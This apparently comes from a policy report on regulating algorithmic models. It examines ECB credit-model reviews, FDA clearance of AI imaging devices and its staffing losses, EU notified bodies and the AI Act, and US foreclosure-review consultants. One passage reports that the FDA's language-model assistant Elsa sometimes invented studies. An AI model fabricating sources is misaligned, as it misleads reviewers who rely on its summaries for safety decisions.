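Before approving a model, German supervisors required the bank to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and they held back models that performed badly. The approved models were slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers from safe to risky. But a model can rank every borrower correctly and still give all of them too low a probability of default. Capital requirements depend on those probabilities, so an examiner who checks only the ranking will miss the error.

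A noticeable drop in estimates for existing borrowers might have alerted supervisors, but there was none when a portfolio moved to the new system. The gap was larger for loans that banks made after the reform than for those they had made in the year before, so a supervisor who tested the model on old loans could reasonably have approved it.

Supervisors also examined models one at a time, with few defaults to judge from. Suppose a bank lends to 200 large companies and reports a default probability of 0.1% for each, when the true figure is 0.5%. If defaults are independent, the chance that no company defaults in a given year is still 37%. Even one default would prove little, because the chance of at least one would be 18% if the bank's estimate were correct. The researchers could see the pattern because they had almost 238,000 yearly records from many banks of loans under approved models.

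This is a strong argument for pooling data across firms, as the ECB later did when it compared its reports. To do that, a regulator needs statisticians and the power to collect the same data from every firm, but it doesn't need to hire anyone who understands the newest algorithms.

### Lessons for machine learning

Much of the ECB's method would work on a machine-learning model that predicts loan defaults. An inspector can compare predicted and actual defaults the same way for a neural network as for a simple formula. The common data request and the second review by a specialist from another country would be just as useful. Bad records would probably do more harm, because a flexible model can learn patterns from errors that a simple formula would not capture.

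The German results are also a warning about letting firms rate the risk of their own AI, as US banks do. Those ratings don't affect how much capital a bank must hold, but a low rating still saves the bank work, so regulators should expect the ratings to be too low on average.

The method would be harder to apply to models that change often. The ECB's system relies on banks asking permission before major changes, and an average investigation took 30 weeks. A lender that retrained its model every month would have replaced it about seven times before the report was final. Inspectors also asked banks to justify the factors in their models, which is much less practical for thousands of factors than for a dozen.

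For generative AI, the main difficulty is deciding what to measure. European law defines a default and specifies how to calculate the average default rate, so the ECB could show that a bank's figure was wrong. No law defines a correct summary of a customer's bank statements, so a regulator would first have to write its own definition.

The ECB also had an unusually convenient remedy for models that understated risk. It could order the bank to multiply the result by 1.2 and hold more capital while fixing the model. This protects depositors fairly well even if nobody yet knows exactly what is wrong with the model. A regulator that finds a model wrongly refusing loans or denying insurance claims has to find the people affected and get the firm to decide their cases again, because a multiplier cannot correct those decisions.

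## The US Food and Drug Administration's medical device center

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves certain models before firms can sell them, much as the ECB does before firms can use them. The FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health reviews hip implants, pacemakers and a growing number of programs used to look for disease in medical scans.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. At the end of 2025 it had 1,451, of which 76% were for radiology. The FDA finds the devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. None of the devices uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

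### An imaging program under review

Suppose a company has trained a neural network to look for bleeding in head CT scans. When the program suspects a bleed, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan, so if the program misses a bleed, the patient waits longer than necessary.

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and AI devices have mostly fallen into Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A Class III device generally needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires the company to provide clinical evidence. Our program would be Class II, and its maker would probably use the 510(k) route. In July 2025, 96% of the AI devices on the FDA's list had taken that route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital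 Health Technologies*.

To get 510(k) clearance, the company has to show that its program is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and performance. If no similar device exists, the company can make a De Novo request, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Viz.ai did this in 2018 for an early program that flagged suspected strokes, and companies with later triage programs could then compare theirs with it.

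Comparing a new program with an earlier device avoids repeating the argument about what such a program should do. But each new device can differ a little from the one before, and after several steps the newest may do a job that nobody tested the original for. A program can also meet the standard by being equivalent to a mediocre one.

The company sends the FDA a description of the software and its training data, a cybersecurity plan, the proposed labelling and a test report. For the test, the company might use 400 stored scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, half of them with bleeding, and have three radiologists decide which scans show bleeding. If the program finds 186 of the 200 bleeds, or 93%, the true figure is probably between 89% and 96%, given the sample size.

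An FDA reviewer would ask how the company chose the scans, whether the radiologists saw the program's answers, and how the program performed for different patients and scanners. Suppose it found 171 of 180 bleeds on scanners from two large manufacturers but only 15 of 20 on scanners from a third. The rate for the third is 75%, but with 20 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The reviewer could ask for more scans from the third manufacturer's scanners, or the company could exclude those scanners from the labelling.

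Even a good test is a poor guide to how the program will work in a hospital. Suppose the program also raised a false alarm on 16 of the 200 scans without bleeding, or 8%. In the test, 92% of its alarms were correct. In a hospital where one scan in twenty shows a bleed, 1,000 scans would produce about 46 correct alarms and 76 false ones. The program would be as accurate as it was in the test, but radiologists might start to ignore its alarms because most were false.

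### What the FDA tests itself

The FDA relies on the company's tests, which its staff can question and partly recalculate. It does not normally run the model on scans of its own.

| Part of the review | What the company supplies | What FDA staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to an earlier device | Its own comparison | Check it against the file on the earlier device |
| Accuracy | A test report and, on request, the result for each scan | Recalculate the figures and split them by scanner, age or sex |
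| The model | A description of its design and training data | Question the description |
| Later changes | A plan for making and testing them | Accept the plan, narrow it or reject it |

The device center also has laboratories, where scientists develop methods for testing devices and advise reviewers on difficult submissions. For example, they have simulated a trial of breast-imaging machines on computer-generated patients. This expertise helps the FDA ask better questions more than it provides an independent check on each product.

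An FDA statistician who recalculates a company's results from data on 400 scans does more than a bank examiner who reads a validation report. But the company chose the scans, and the statistician could not tell from the data if it had tested the program at six hospitals and reported only the best four.

The FDA could reduce this problem by keeping a secret collection of scans and running each new program on it. The computing would be cheap, but collecting the scans would be harder because the FDA would need hospitals' permission, radiologists to label the images, and new scans every year or two as machines changed. Since many companies make programs for the same few conditions, one collection could serve dozens of reviews.

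### Planning for the next version

The FDA's system is designed for devices that change little after approval. A company that retrains its model may therefore need a new 510(k), which discourages it from fixing known weaknesses. In 2022, Congress allowed companies to include a predetermined change control plan in their applications. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make and how it will assess them. If a later change follows the plan, the company doesn't have to apply again.

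The plan for our program might allow retraining on scans from the third manufacturer. The company could release a new version if that version found at least 95% of the bleeds in a test of 200.

The reviewer should ask how many attempts the company gets. Suppose the retraining doesn't help and every version still finds 93% of bleeds. Each version would have about a one in six chance of reaching 95% by luck. If the company trained ten versions and tested each on fresh scans, there would be about an 84% chance that at least one would pass. The company could then release a version that was no better while following its plan exactly.

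Someone trained in statistics would probably notice this, but a reviewer new to machine learning might not. The review of the plan also matters more than an ordinary review, because the FDA may not review later versions before patients encounter them.

### Software that no one at the FDA reviews

In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including programs for administration, patient records and healthy lifestyles. It also excluded some software that advises doctors, if the doctors can independently review the basis for the advice.

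In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance on wellness products and decision support, which the Congressional Research Service calls a somewhat deregulatory approach. Under the new decision-support guidance, the FDA generally does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is medically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Our CT program would not benefit, because the exclusion for decision-support software does not apply to software that analyses medical images. The FDA had also considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) review.

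Exemptions let a short-staffed agency concentrate on riskier products, but some give up more oversight than others. The maker of a device exempt from 510(k) review must still report adverse events and follow manufacturing rules. Makers of software that is not legally a device don't have these duties, so the FDA may never learn that excluding the software was a mistake. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites reports that AI diagnostic programs and therapy chatbots are entering the market in large numbers, many without FDA oversight.

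### The people who left

In February 2025, the Trump administration dismissed hundreds of FDA employees on probation, most of whom had worked there for less than two years. Selecting people by probationary status was particularly bad for an agency that had recently been recruiting AI specialists. The device center had more than 2,000 employees at the time. The dismissals reduced its AI and digital health teams, and those dismissed included AI researchers and staff with doctorates who helped evaluate imaging devices, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center*. Troy Tazbaz, the director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, had also recently left.

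The FDA called back many of the dismissed employees, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site. But in April it cut regulatory, administrative and communications staff, and many experienced employees then retired early or found other work. A current reviewer said several divisions had no team leads because the leads had all gone to industry.

Reviewers who leave for industry also do less work before they go. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, Senator Amy Klobuchar said in 2025 that experienced reviewers were reportedly withdrawing from reviews while they looked for jobs, as FDA rules require. The rule is a sensible protection against conflicts of interest, but when many reviewers are resigning, it takes them off reviews months before they leave.

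The FDA lost about 21% of its workforce, or more than 4,400 people, between September 2024 and January 2026. The government's data did not include a separate figure for the device center. The center usually publishes its headcount in its annual report but left it out of the 2025 report, and its parent department did not answer requests for the number in spring 2026. MedTech Dive reported that a formal records request had still not produced a figure by July. If the center lost the same share of its staff as the FDA overall, it lost about 420 people. The true number could be quite different, and it would not show how many of those people understood machine learning.

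The center has since begun to rebuild. In October 2026, its director, Michelle Tarver, said it was on a hiring spree (Reuter, 2026, *Medtech leaders discuss AI, cybersecurity and M&A at AdvaMed's The MedTech Conference*). The FDA as a whole still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Sean Boyd, who used to run one of the center's offices, told MedTech Dive that a new reviewer takes two to three years to train. A reviewer who started in October 2026 would therefore be fully trained in late 2028 at the earliest.

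Losing support staff also hurt technical work, because even inspectors with software expertise have to get to the factory. In early 2025, FDA investigators needed approval for each trip, and some came home with thousands of dollars in travel charges on their credit cards and nobody to process their expenses.

### Targets met with fewer people

The device center still kept up with its work by its own measures. As of September 1, 2025, it had met or was on track to meet its main review targets, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Tarver*. It authorised 124 novel devices in 2025, up from 120 in 2024. It also issued 59 warning letters and posted 110 recall notices that year, more than in 2024.

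Scott Whitaker, head of the device makers' trade group AdvaMed, predicted in February 2025 that the loss of recent AI hires would "dramatically slow review times". In October, he said he had not yet seen the center fall behind, though he said he lacked current information on all pending applications. Whitaker had good reason to complain about delays, so this is good evidence that the center kept up in the first months.

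FDA device reviews took longer in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, according to an analysis by the investment firm BTIG that MedTech Dive cited. The average 510(k) clearance took about 156 days and the average original PMA about 599 days. The FDA and industry have a shared goal of 285 days for PMAs.

The FDA can meet its main review targets even when companies wait longer than the target times, because the targets exclude some days. For a 510(k), the FDA aims to raise any serious problems within 60 days and to decide 95% of cases within 90 "FDA days", which exclude the time a company spends answering a formal letter. If the FDA sends a letter on day 60, the company takes 75 days to reply, and the FDA clears the device 20 days later, the company has waited 155 days. Only 80 of those are FDA days, so the decision falls within the 90-day target.

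The figures are also hard to compare. The FDA groups 510(k) applications by the year it received them and drops the longest and shortest 2% before averaging. A few old, difficult cases could raise an average of recent decisions without affecting the FDA's average for this year's applications.

### Whether fast reviews are good reviews

A reviewer with too many files can meet the 60-day target by sending a vague letter. The company then spends longer working out what the FDA wants, and that time does not count against the agency. Lawyers for device makers told MedTech Dive that letters had become less detailed and that new reviewers sometimes reversed their predecessors' positions. In one case, the FDA gave a company advice on analysing its AI's performance and changed its expectations a year later. These lawyers represent companies that want quick approval, and a new reviewer who asks for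 more evidence may be right, but unclear letters are a problem either way.

Researchers have mostly had to rely on public documents to judge whether the devices work. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 AI devices, or 43%. Only 22 of the 521 had evidence from randomised trials.

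*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) reviewed the FDA's summaries of 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Nearly half of the summaries omitted the study design, 53% omitted the size of the training sample, 95.5% had no demographic information, and only three reported patient outcomes.

These studies show how little doctors can find out about the devices they use. The FDA may have seen more, because companies also submit confidential evidence to it. Not every device needs a randomised trial. A program that measures tumour volume can reasonably be compared with careful manual measurements, but one that changes which patients doctors see first ought to have some evidence of how it affects patients.

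Recalls provide a more direct check. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, most often for wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Better testing before sale might have found errors that appeared so soon. However, a software recall often means that the company sends out a correction, and a company that monitors its product carefully may have more recalls.

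Adverse event reports are even weaker evidence. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death), which concerned only 36 of the 691 devices they studied. The low numbers are only slightly reassuring, because a wrong answer is much harder to notice than a frozen screen. If our program fails to flag a bleed and the radiologist finds it two hours later, the hospital may blame the delay on a busy night and not report it.

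These studies cover devices authorised before the staff cuts, so they cannot show whether the cuts made reviews worse. Recall figures will not show this soon either. About 6% of the devices in Lee's sample had a recall. If worse reviews raised this to 9%, a researcher would need about 1,200 devices from before the cuts and 1,200 from after them to detect the difference reliably, by the same formula as in the insurance example. The FDA authorised 295 AI devices in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. At that rate, it would take about four years to reach 1,200, and longer for the recalls to happen.

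Experienced outside reviewers could find out more quickly by re-examining a random sample of, say, 50 recent files, without knowing what the FDA had decided, and counting the serious problems that the original reviewers missed. The FDA's quality staff already audit deficiency letters, so the agency has people who know how to organise such a check.

### Fees and the agreement behind them

Device makers pay for part of the FDA's review work. In fiscal 2026, the standard fee was $26,067 for a 510(k) and $579,272 for a PMA. A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA authorises its product. It cannot choose its reviewer at the FDA, as it can when it uses one of Europe's private certifiers or one of the few private reviewers that the FDA accredits.

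The industry has influence because it negotiates what the fees are for. Every five years, the FDA and trade groups agree on fees and performance goals, then send them to Congress. The current authority to collect fees expires on September 30, 2027 (FDA, 2026). Under the existing agreement, companies agreed to pay more so that the device center could hire more than 500 people, according to MedTech Dive. If the center did lose about 420, the cuts undid much of the hiring that the industry had paid for.

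The draft of the next agreement, FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, commits the agency to continue developing expertise in generative and agentic AI, among other digital technologies. Specialists in these technologies would also help review change control plans. The draft sets no target number for these specialists or for new staff overall, but it requires each of the center's main review offices to have at least one expert on evidence from everyday medical care. It would be reasonable to require at least one AI expert in each office too.

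The center would have to report its staff numbers by office twice a year and its hires once a year. According to the FDA's published minutes, the industry asked during the negotiations for some figures below the office level, and the agency expressed concerns. Those figures would also be useful to the public, because a large office's total could hide the loss of its only two machine-learning specialists.

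Device makers, like financial firms, want reviewers who understand their products, so this dispute does not fit a simple story of capture in which companies want a weak regulator. They also want quick decisions, and the draft's goals reflect this, since most of the numerical targets concern time. One target concerns the quality of letters and requires reviewers to explain the basis for 95% of the problems they raise. None of the main review goals measures how often an authorised device later proves inaccurate.

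The draft MDUFA VI letter gives companies a more formal role in one area. If an outside organisation that develops real-world evidence for device reviews receives fee money, its governing board must include at least four industry representatives, and they must make up at least a quarter of its members. The draft gives patient groups no similar guarantee. Trade groups and regulatory experts broadly supported the agreement at the public stage but remained concerned about staffing and accountability for hiring, according to MichBio's *Stakeholders Generally Back Draft MDUFA VI Letter Despite Concerns*. The final version is due in Congress by January 15, 2027.

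### Advisers and an AI assistant

The FDA can also get help from outside experts. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee has devoted two meetings to generative AI devices. Other committees advise on individual products, mainly those that need PMA. When the FDA consults one, it allows itself 320 days for a decision instead of 180. Advisers can bring knowledge that the agency lacks, and the public can watch most of their meetings. But a committee that meets once or twice a year cannot help with several hundred AI devices, and most 510(k)s never go to one. The draft fee agreement allows the center to use contractors for everyday work. As with contract examiners in insurance, this raises questions about the contractors' other clients.

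In June 2025, the FDA introduced Elsa, a large language model assistant that helps staff read, write and summarise. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, promoted Elsa and several other internal AI tools to shorten scientific reviews, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA's list of authorized AI-powered medical devices quietly grows*. Current and former FDA officials told CNN that summer that Elsa sometimes invented studies. The FDA is about to have many new reviewers. Experienced reviewers will often notice an invented study, but new reviewers with deadlines are more likely to trust it.

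Elsa is probably more useful for tasks whose results a person can check quickly. For our CT program, it could write the code that splits the test results by scanner, and a statistician could confirm the totals in a few minutes. It could also list every place where the company's summary differs from its full report. The FDA has not published a study comparing reviews done with and without Elsa. It could run one fairly easily by giving old files to two groups of reviewers.

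### Generative AI devices

The FDA will soon need more of this expertise. In March 2026, it gave RecovryAI's generative AI product for patients a "breakthrough" designation, which gives the company closer contact with reviewers but not permission to sell the product. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate such devices. Its discussion paper proposes assessing their competence with benchmark tests and then confirming it in clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

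This resembles how medical schools assess students, and it suits a product that can answer almost any question. But grading free-text answers would take much more work than checking 400 scans for bleeding. If two doctors each spent five minutes grading each of 500 answers, they would need about 83 hours in total for one version of one product.

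## Europe's private certifiers and national AI authorities

In the United States, the maker of the CT program that looks for bleeding would apply to the FDA. To sell the program in the European Union, it would hire a notified body, a private or semi-public organisation that a national authority has approved to certify products.

### How a notified body certifies a device

European law sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Makers of most class I devices can declare compliance themselves, but devices in the higher classes need certification from a notified body. Software that gives doctors information for a diagnosis is at least class IIa, so our CT program needs this certification.

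The company can choose a notified body in any EU country, because a certificate from one body lets it sell in all of them. It signs a contract with the body and pays the fees. Assessors read the technical file, which includes test reports and clinical evidence. Like FDA reviewers, they mostly judge tests that the company ran. Auditors also visit the company to inspect its quality system, the procedures it uses to design, test and monitor its products.

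Notified bodies review the documentation of each class III product, but for most class IIa and IIb devices they review only a sample from the company's range. If our company sold five similar imaging programs, its certificate could cover all five after assessors had read the full file on one or two. By February 2026, notified bodies had issued 12,036 certificates for quality systems under the current device law and 6,203 for products. These figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a European Commission-funded survey of all 53 notified bodies for devices and diagnostic tests.

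After certification, the notified body audits the company about once a year and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. A national device authority investigates serious incidents and can order a product off the market. Governments also supervise the notified bodies. An official who wants to know whether a CT program works therefore relies on the notified body's review of the company's tests.

### The PIP breast implants

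The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. PIP had approval to use a medical-grade gel, but for years it filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010 while following up reports of ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

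TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved gel. An auditor could have compared the factory's purchases with its output using ordinary accounting, without any knowledge of silicone.

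The Court of Justice held that the law at the time required notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's federal court then rejected the patient's claim, although in 2020 it ruled in another case that notified bodies can be liable to patients. French courts disagreed with one another until 2021, when the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. PIP had deceived the company, as the company maintained, but inspections are meant partly to detect such deception.

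An AI company could commit a similar fraud by showing its certifier one model and selling another. The certifier could detect this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model in a hospital with that of the model it assessed. The comparison takes seconds, but the certifier would have to take the hospital model's fingerprint itself, since a dishonest company would send the approved model's file. If the model runs on the company's servers, the certifier could submit test scans as an ordinary customer and check whether the answers match those of the approved version.

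### What the 2017 regulation changed

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation has applied since May 2021. Every notified body had to apply again for authorisation under it. National authorities now assess applicants jointly with experts from the Commission and other countries, which makes it harder for a government to favour a weak certifier at home. Notified bodies need enough expert staff of their own to judge contractors' work, and they generally have to change a company's lead auditor after three years. A company must disclose whether another body has already refused its application.

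Notified bodies also have to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples from production. This is a direct response to PIP, but the minimum is low. If the visit comes at a random time in each five-year period, a company that cheats for one year has a four-in-five chance of not being visited during that year.

Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012. Only 18 were authorised under the new regulation at the end of 2020, and 52 at the end of 2025, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' trade association.

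### Waiting times and staff

About half of the bodies that had certified both a product and its maker's quality system said this usually took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract. Another 41% said it took longer. The bodies estimated these times themselves, and the percentages count small and large certifiers equally.

The certifiers caused less than half of the delay. Manufacturers' own work took up 58% of the time on average, according to *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, the Portuguese institute IPN's summary of a 2025 survey. In an 18-month case, the notified body accounts for about seven and a half months. By February 2026, only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the files they received were complete.

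At the end of 2025, notified bodies had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time people working on assessments, including 1,132 outside contractors, according to a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute. That is about one person for every three clients. The survey counts 854 staff with clinical expertise but, like the NAIC's survey of insurance departments, gives no figure for staff with machine learning expertise.

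Team-NB reported that its members' staff shrank in 2025 for the first time in over ten years, with 8% fewer employees and 21% fewer contractors on assessment work. The Austrian institute found that the number of contractors fell by 11% in the second half of 2025 but the number of employees rose by 4%. The surveys cover different periods, and Team-NB's leaves out 11 of the notified bodies, so both may be right.

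Neither survey shows a general shortage yet. Of the 52 bodies that certify devices, 48 were accepting new clients, and they rarely cited a lack of resources when refusing applications. However, 22 said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with certificates under the old law had finished moving their devices to the new one. The deadlines are the end of 2027 and 2028, and 48 bodies said companies were asking to submit their files later than planned. A queue could therefore form just as the AI Act's duties for devices begin.

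New Commission rules on notified bodies' quotations and timelines will apply to contracts signed from February 2027. The bodies doubt they have the resources to comply, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Manufacturers have good reason to want predictable dates. A consultancy's study cited by RAPS found that more than half of EU device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the law's complexity. But a certifier can meet a deadline by reviewing less thoroughly, as the FDA can.

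### Our CT program under the AI Act

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. That covers the vast majority of AI devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The company behind our CT program will have to show how it chose and checked its training data, managed risks, kept logs and allowed for human oversight. It will also have to show that the program is accurate, robust and secure. The same notified body will check all this as part of the ordinary device assessment.

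The Act gives certifiers more technical powers than FDA reviewers normally use. Under its Annex VII, a notified body can obtain the company's training and test data. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also demand the trained model, including its parameters, once it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking. An assessor who doubted our program's results on one manufacturer's scanners could run it on new scans instead of asking the company to do so.

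Certifiers may be reluctant to use these powers, because one that tests more than its competitors will take longer and charge more. *Regulating AI Agents* observes that the relevant technical standard offers ways to measure accuracy but sets no threshold that a system must reach. Two notified bodies could therefore both find that the program detects 93% of bleeds and disagree about whether that is enough.

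Notified bodies will need separate authorisation for this work. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, introduced codes for different technologies, so a body may be authorised to assess image analysis but not generative AI. This is sensible because someone who can judge a program that sorts scans may know little about chatbots.

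Existing device certifiers can assess AI before they receive the new authorisation if an authority has already checked that they meet the Act's requirements on independence, competence and staff. They must apply for the authorisation by January 28, 2028. A recital describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from July 27, 2026. If authorities take that literally, the power would expire six months before the duties for devices begin in August 2028, and certifiers still waiting for authorisation would have to stop assessing AI.

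Team-NB responded to the political agreement on these changes by predicting bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" for devices. It expected authorisation procedures to begin in early 2027 at the earliest. Its members would benefit from an easier procedure, but the dates support their concern. A company that needs a certificate by August 2, 2028 and expects an 18-month assessment would need to sign its contract by February 2027.

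Companies can avoid the rush by selling their devices before the deadline. The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption spares certifiers from reassessing every old device at once, but gives companies a reason to delay major improvements, as the FDA's rules on new versions did.

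### What governments must provide

EU countries had until August 2, 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. Article 70 requires governments to give these authorities adequate money, technical resources and staff, including enough permanently available people who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. Governments must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate. The Act sets no minimum number of staff, so each government judges whether its own budget is adequate.

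For banks, insurers and devices, the Act normally gives the job to the existing sector regulator.

| AI system | Who assesses it before use | National authority | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT program that looks for bleeding | Notified body | Device regulator | August 2, 2028 |
| Model that scores people's credit | Its developer | Financial supervisor, when a bank uses it | December 2, 2027 |
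| Model that prices life or health insurance | Its developer | Financial or insurance supervisor | December 2, 2027 |

In 2025, Ireland named its central bank to oversee AI in financial services and its Health Products Regulatory Authority to oversee AI in medical devices. Italy left financial services to its central bank and its insurance and securities regulators. Germany's government proposed its financial supervisor, BaFin, for that sector and its telecoms and energy regulator for most others. These agencies know their industries, but a bank supervisor used to checking whether a credit model endangers the bank will also have to check whether it treats applicants fairly. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include car insurers' pricing models.

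Because developers assess their own credit and insurance models, the national authority may be the first outsider to check them. It can demand the documentation and datasets, make unannounced inspections and, under certain conditions, see the source code. It also has to look for systems that companies have wrongly left out of the high-risk category. This will take judgment. In a study cited by *Regulating AI Agents*, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

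Many governments missed the 2025 deadline. In March 2026, the German device industry was still waiting for the government to name the competent authorities, according to *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), a position paper by the trade association BVMed. When the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties in July, they acknowledged that countries had been late to set up their authorities and certification systems. The postponement gives governments more time to hire, but they could also use it to put off paying for staff.

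Countries were still deciding the size of their authorities in 2026, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, and a German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body. Delaware's whole insurance department had about as many staff in 2020, but the German staff would deal with AI in many industries. They would also run a help desk and a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI under official supervision before selling it.

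Ahern (2025) notes in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that governments are expected to promote innovation and explain the Act as well as supervise and enforce it. A sandbox could teach officials a lot about how companies build models. But regulators elsewhere have found sandboxes expensive to run, and only the firms that take part benefit directly. Officials who have spent a year helping a company may also find it harder to penalise it later. With only 100 staff, Germany would have trouble creating separate teams for support and enforcement.

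### Private reviewers in the United States

Since the late 1990s, makers of some low- and moderate-risk devices have been able to submit a 510(k) application to a private reviewer that the FDA accredits. The company chooses and pays the reviewer instead of paying the FDA's fee. Unlike a European notified body, which issues the certificate itself, the reviewer sends a report and recommendation to the FDA, which aims to make the final decision within 30 days.

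Companies have used this route for only a small share of applications. FDA staff often repeated the private reviewers' work, which cancelled much of the time saved. In its 2017 fee agreement with the industry, the agency agreed to improve the private reviewers' training and stop routinely repeating their reviews. Ending routine repeats makes sense for reviewers with a good record, but the FDA still needs to repeat some reviews to find out which reviewers have one.

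Keeping the final decision in one agency also makes copied test data easier to catch. In 2024, the FDA warned device makers that some private laboratories had supplied data that was fabricated or copied from other applications. These laboratories tested devices and did not review applications, but companies choose and pay them much as they do private reviewers. Because every application goes to the FDA, its staff can notice when two contain the same results. In Europe, two companies with the same results might use different notified bodies, and neither body would see the match.

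### Competition for clients and the skills of the state

The strongest argument for private certifiers is that they have many more people than governments do. Europe's notified bodies employ thousands of assessors, and manufacturers pay for them. These bodies can hire specialists at market salaries and spread the cost over clients in many countries. A small country, like a small insurance department, could hardly keep such a team busy. If one notified body is full or lacks the right expertise, a manufacturer can try another.

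Competition can also reward leniency. In 2012, reporters for the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with the same faults as a recalled one, and found a notified body prepared to approve it. Under the current regulation, which came later, a body that does this risks losing its authorisation. But companies still choose and pay the body that certifies their devices, and field experiments in other industries suggest that this makes auditors less truthful. The pressure is probably greatest on small certifiers, and 33 of Team-NB's 41 members had issued fewer than 300 certificates each.

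Published figures do not show how strict any certifier is. Notified bodies had refused 989 of about 31,900 device applications (3%) by February 2026, but the most common reasons were that the device fell outside the body's authorisation or the file was incomplete. A manufacturer that expects to fail can also withdraw its application before the body refuses it. Governments could learn more if each body reported how many serious faults it found and how often it required changes before issuing a certificate.

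Officials who never assess a device themselves will struggle to judge a certifier's work, just as insurance departments struggle to judge their contractors' work. Experienced assessors could teach them, but officials who rely on notified bodies for training would tend to adopt those bodies' view of what is good enough.

National authorities could maintain their skills by retesting some devices. Each year, they might jointly choose 20 certified AI devices at random, obtain the versions that hospitals use and test them on scans the companies had never seen. If one device in ten had a serious fault its certifier had missed, and the tests were good enough to reveal it, the authorities would have an 88% chance of finding at least one such device in the first year. This would also give officials from countries with few AI companies regular practice in testing.

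## Consultants hired by banks on a regulator's order

A European device maker hires a notified body before it can sell a product, but American bank regulators sometimes order a bank to hire an outside firm after something has gone wrong. The firm's job is either to fix the problem or to find out how bad it was. Senator Sherrod Brown said at the Senate Banking Committee's April 2013 hearing, *Outsourcing Accountability*, that nearly a third of the OCC's legal actions since 2008 had required a bank to hire a consultant.

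Daniel Stipano, an OCC lawyer, told the senators that consultants have expertise and staff that banks, especially small ones, lack, and that they are independent of the department they review. Richard Ashton of the Federal Reserve added that consultants do work the bank would otherwise do itself, so regulators give up none of their own responsibilities. This description fits a consultant who repairs a small bank's bookkeeping, but it fits less well when regulators rely on the consultant to count the customers a bank has wronged, as they did after the foreclosure crisis.

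### The Independent Foreclosure Review

In September 2010, reports emerged that mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments on home loans and carry out foreclosures, were signing court documents without checking them. Examiners visited 14 of the largest servicers and found critical weaknesses. In April 2011, regulators ordered each of the 14 to hire a consultant to search its 2009 and 2010 foreclosures for borrowers who had lost money because of the servicer's mistakes. The servicer would then compensate them. About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible.

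Each servicer proposed its own consultant. Regulators checked the consultant's independence and approved a letter describing how it would do the work. According to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013), the 14 consultant teams came from seven consulting and accounting firms, and more than ten law firms advised them. The OCC dismissed one consultant in May 2012 over concerns about its independence.

Borrowers submitted more than 510,000 requests for review. Consultants selected roughly 300,000 more files, taking every case in a few high-risk categories, such as military families, and samples from other categories.

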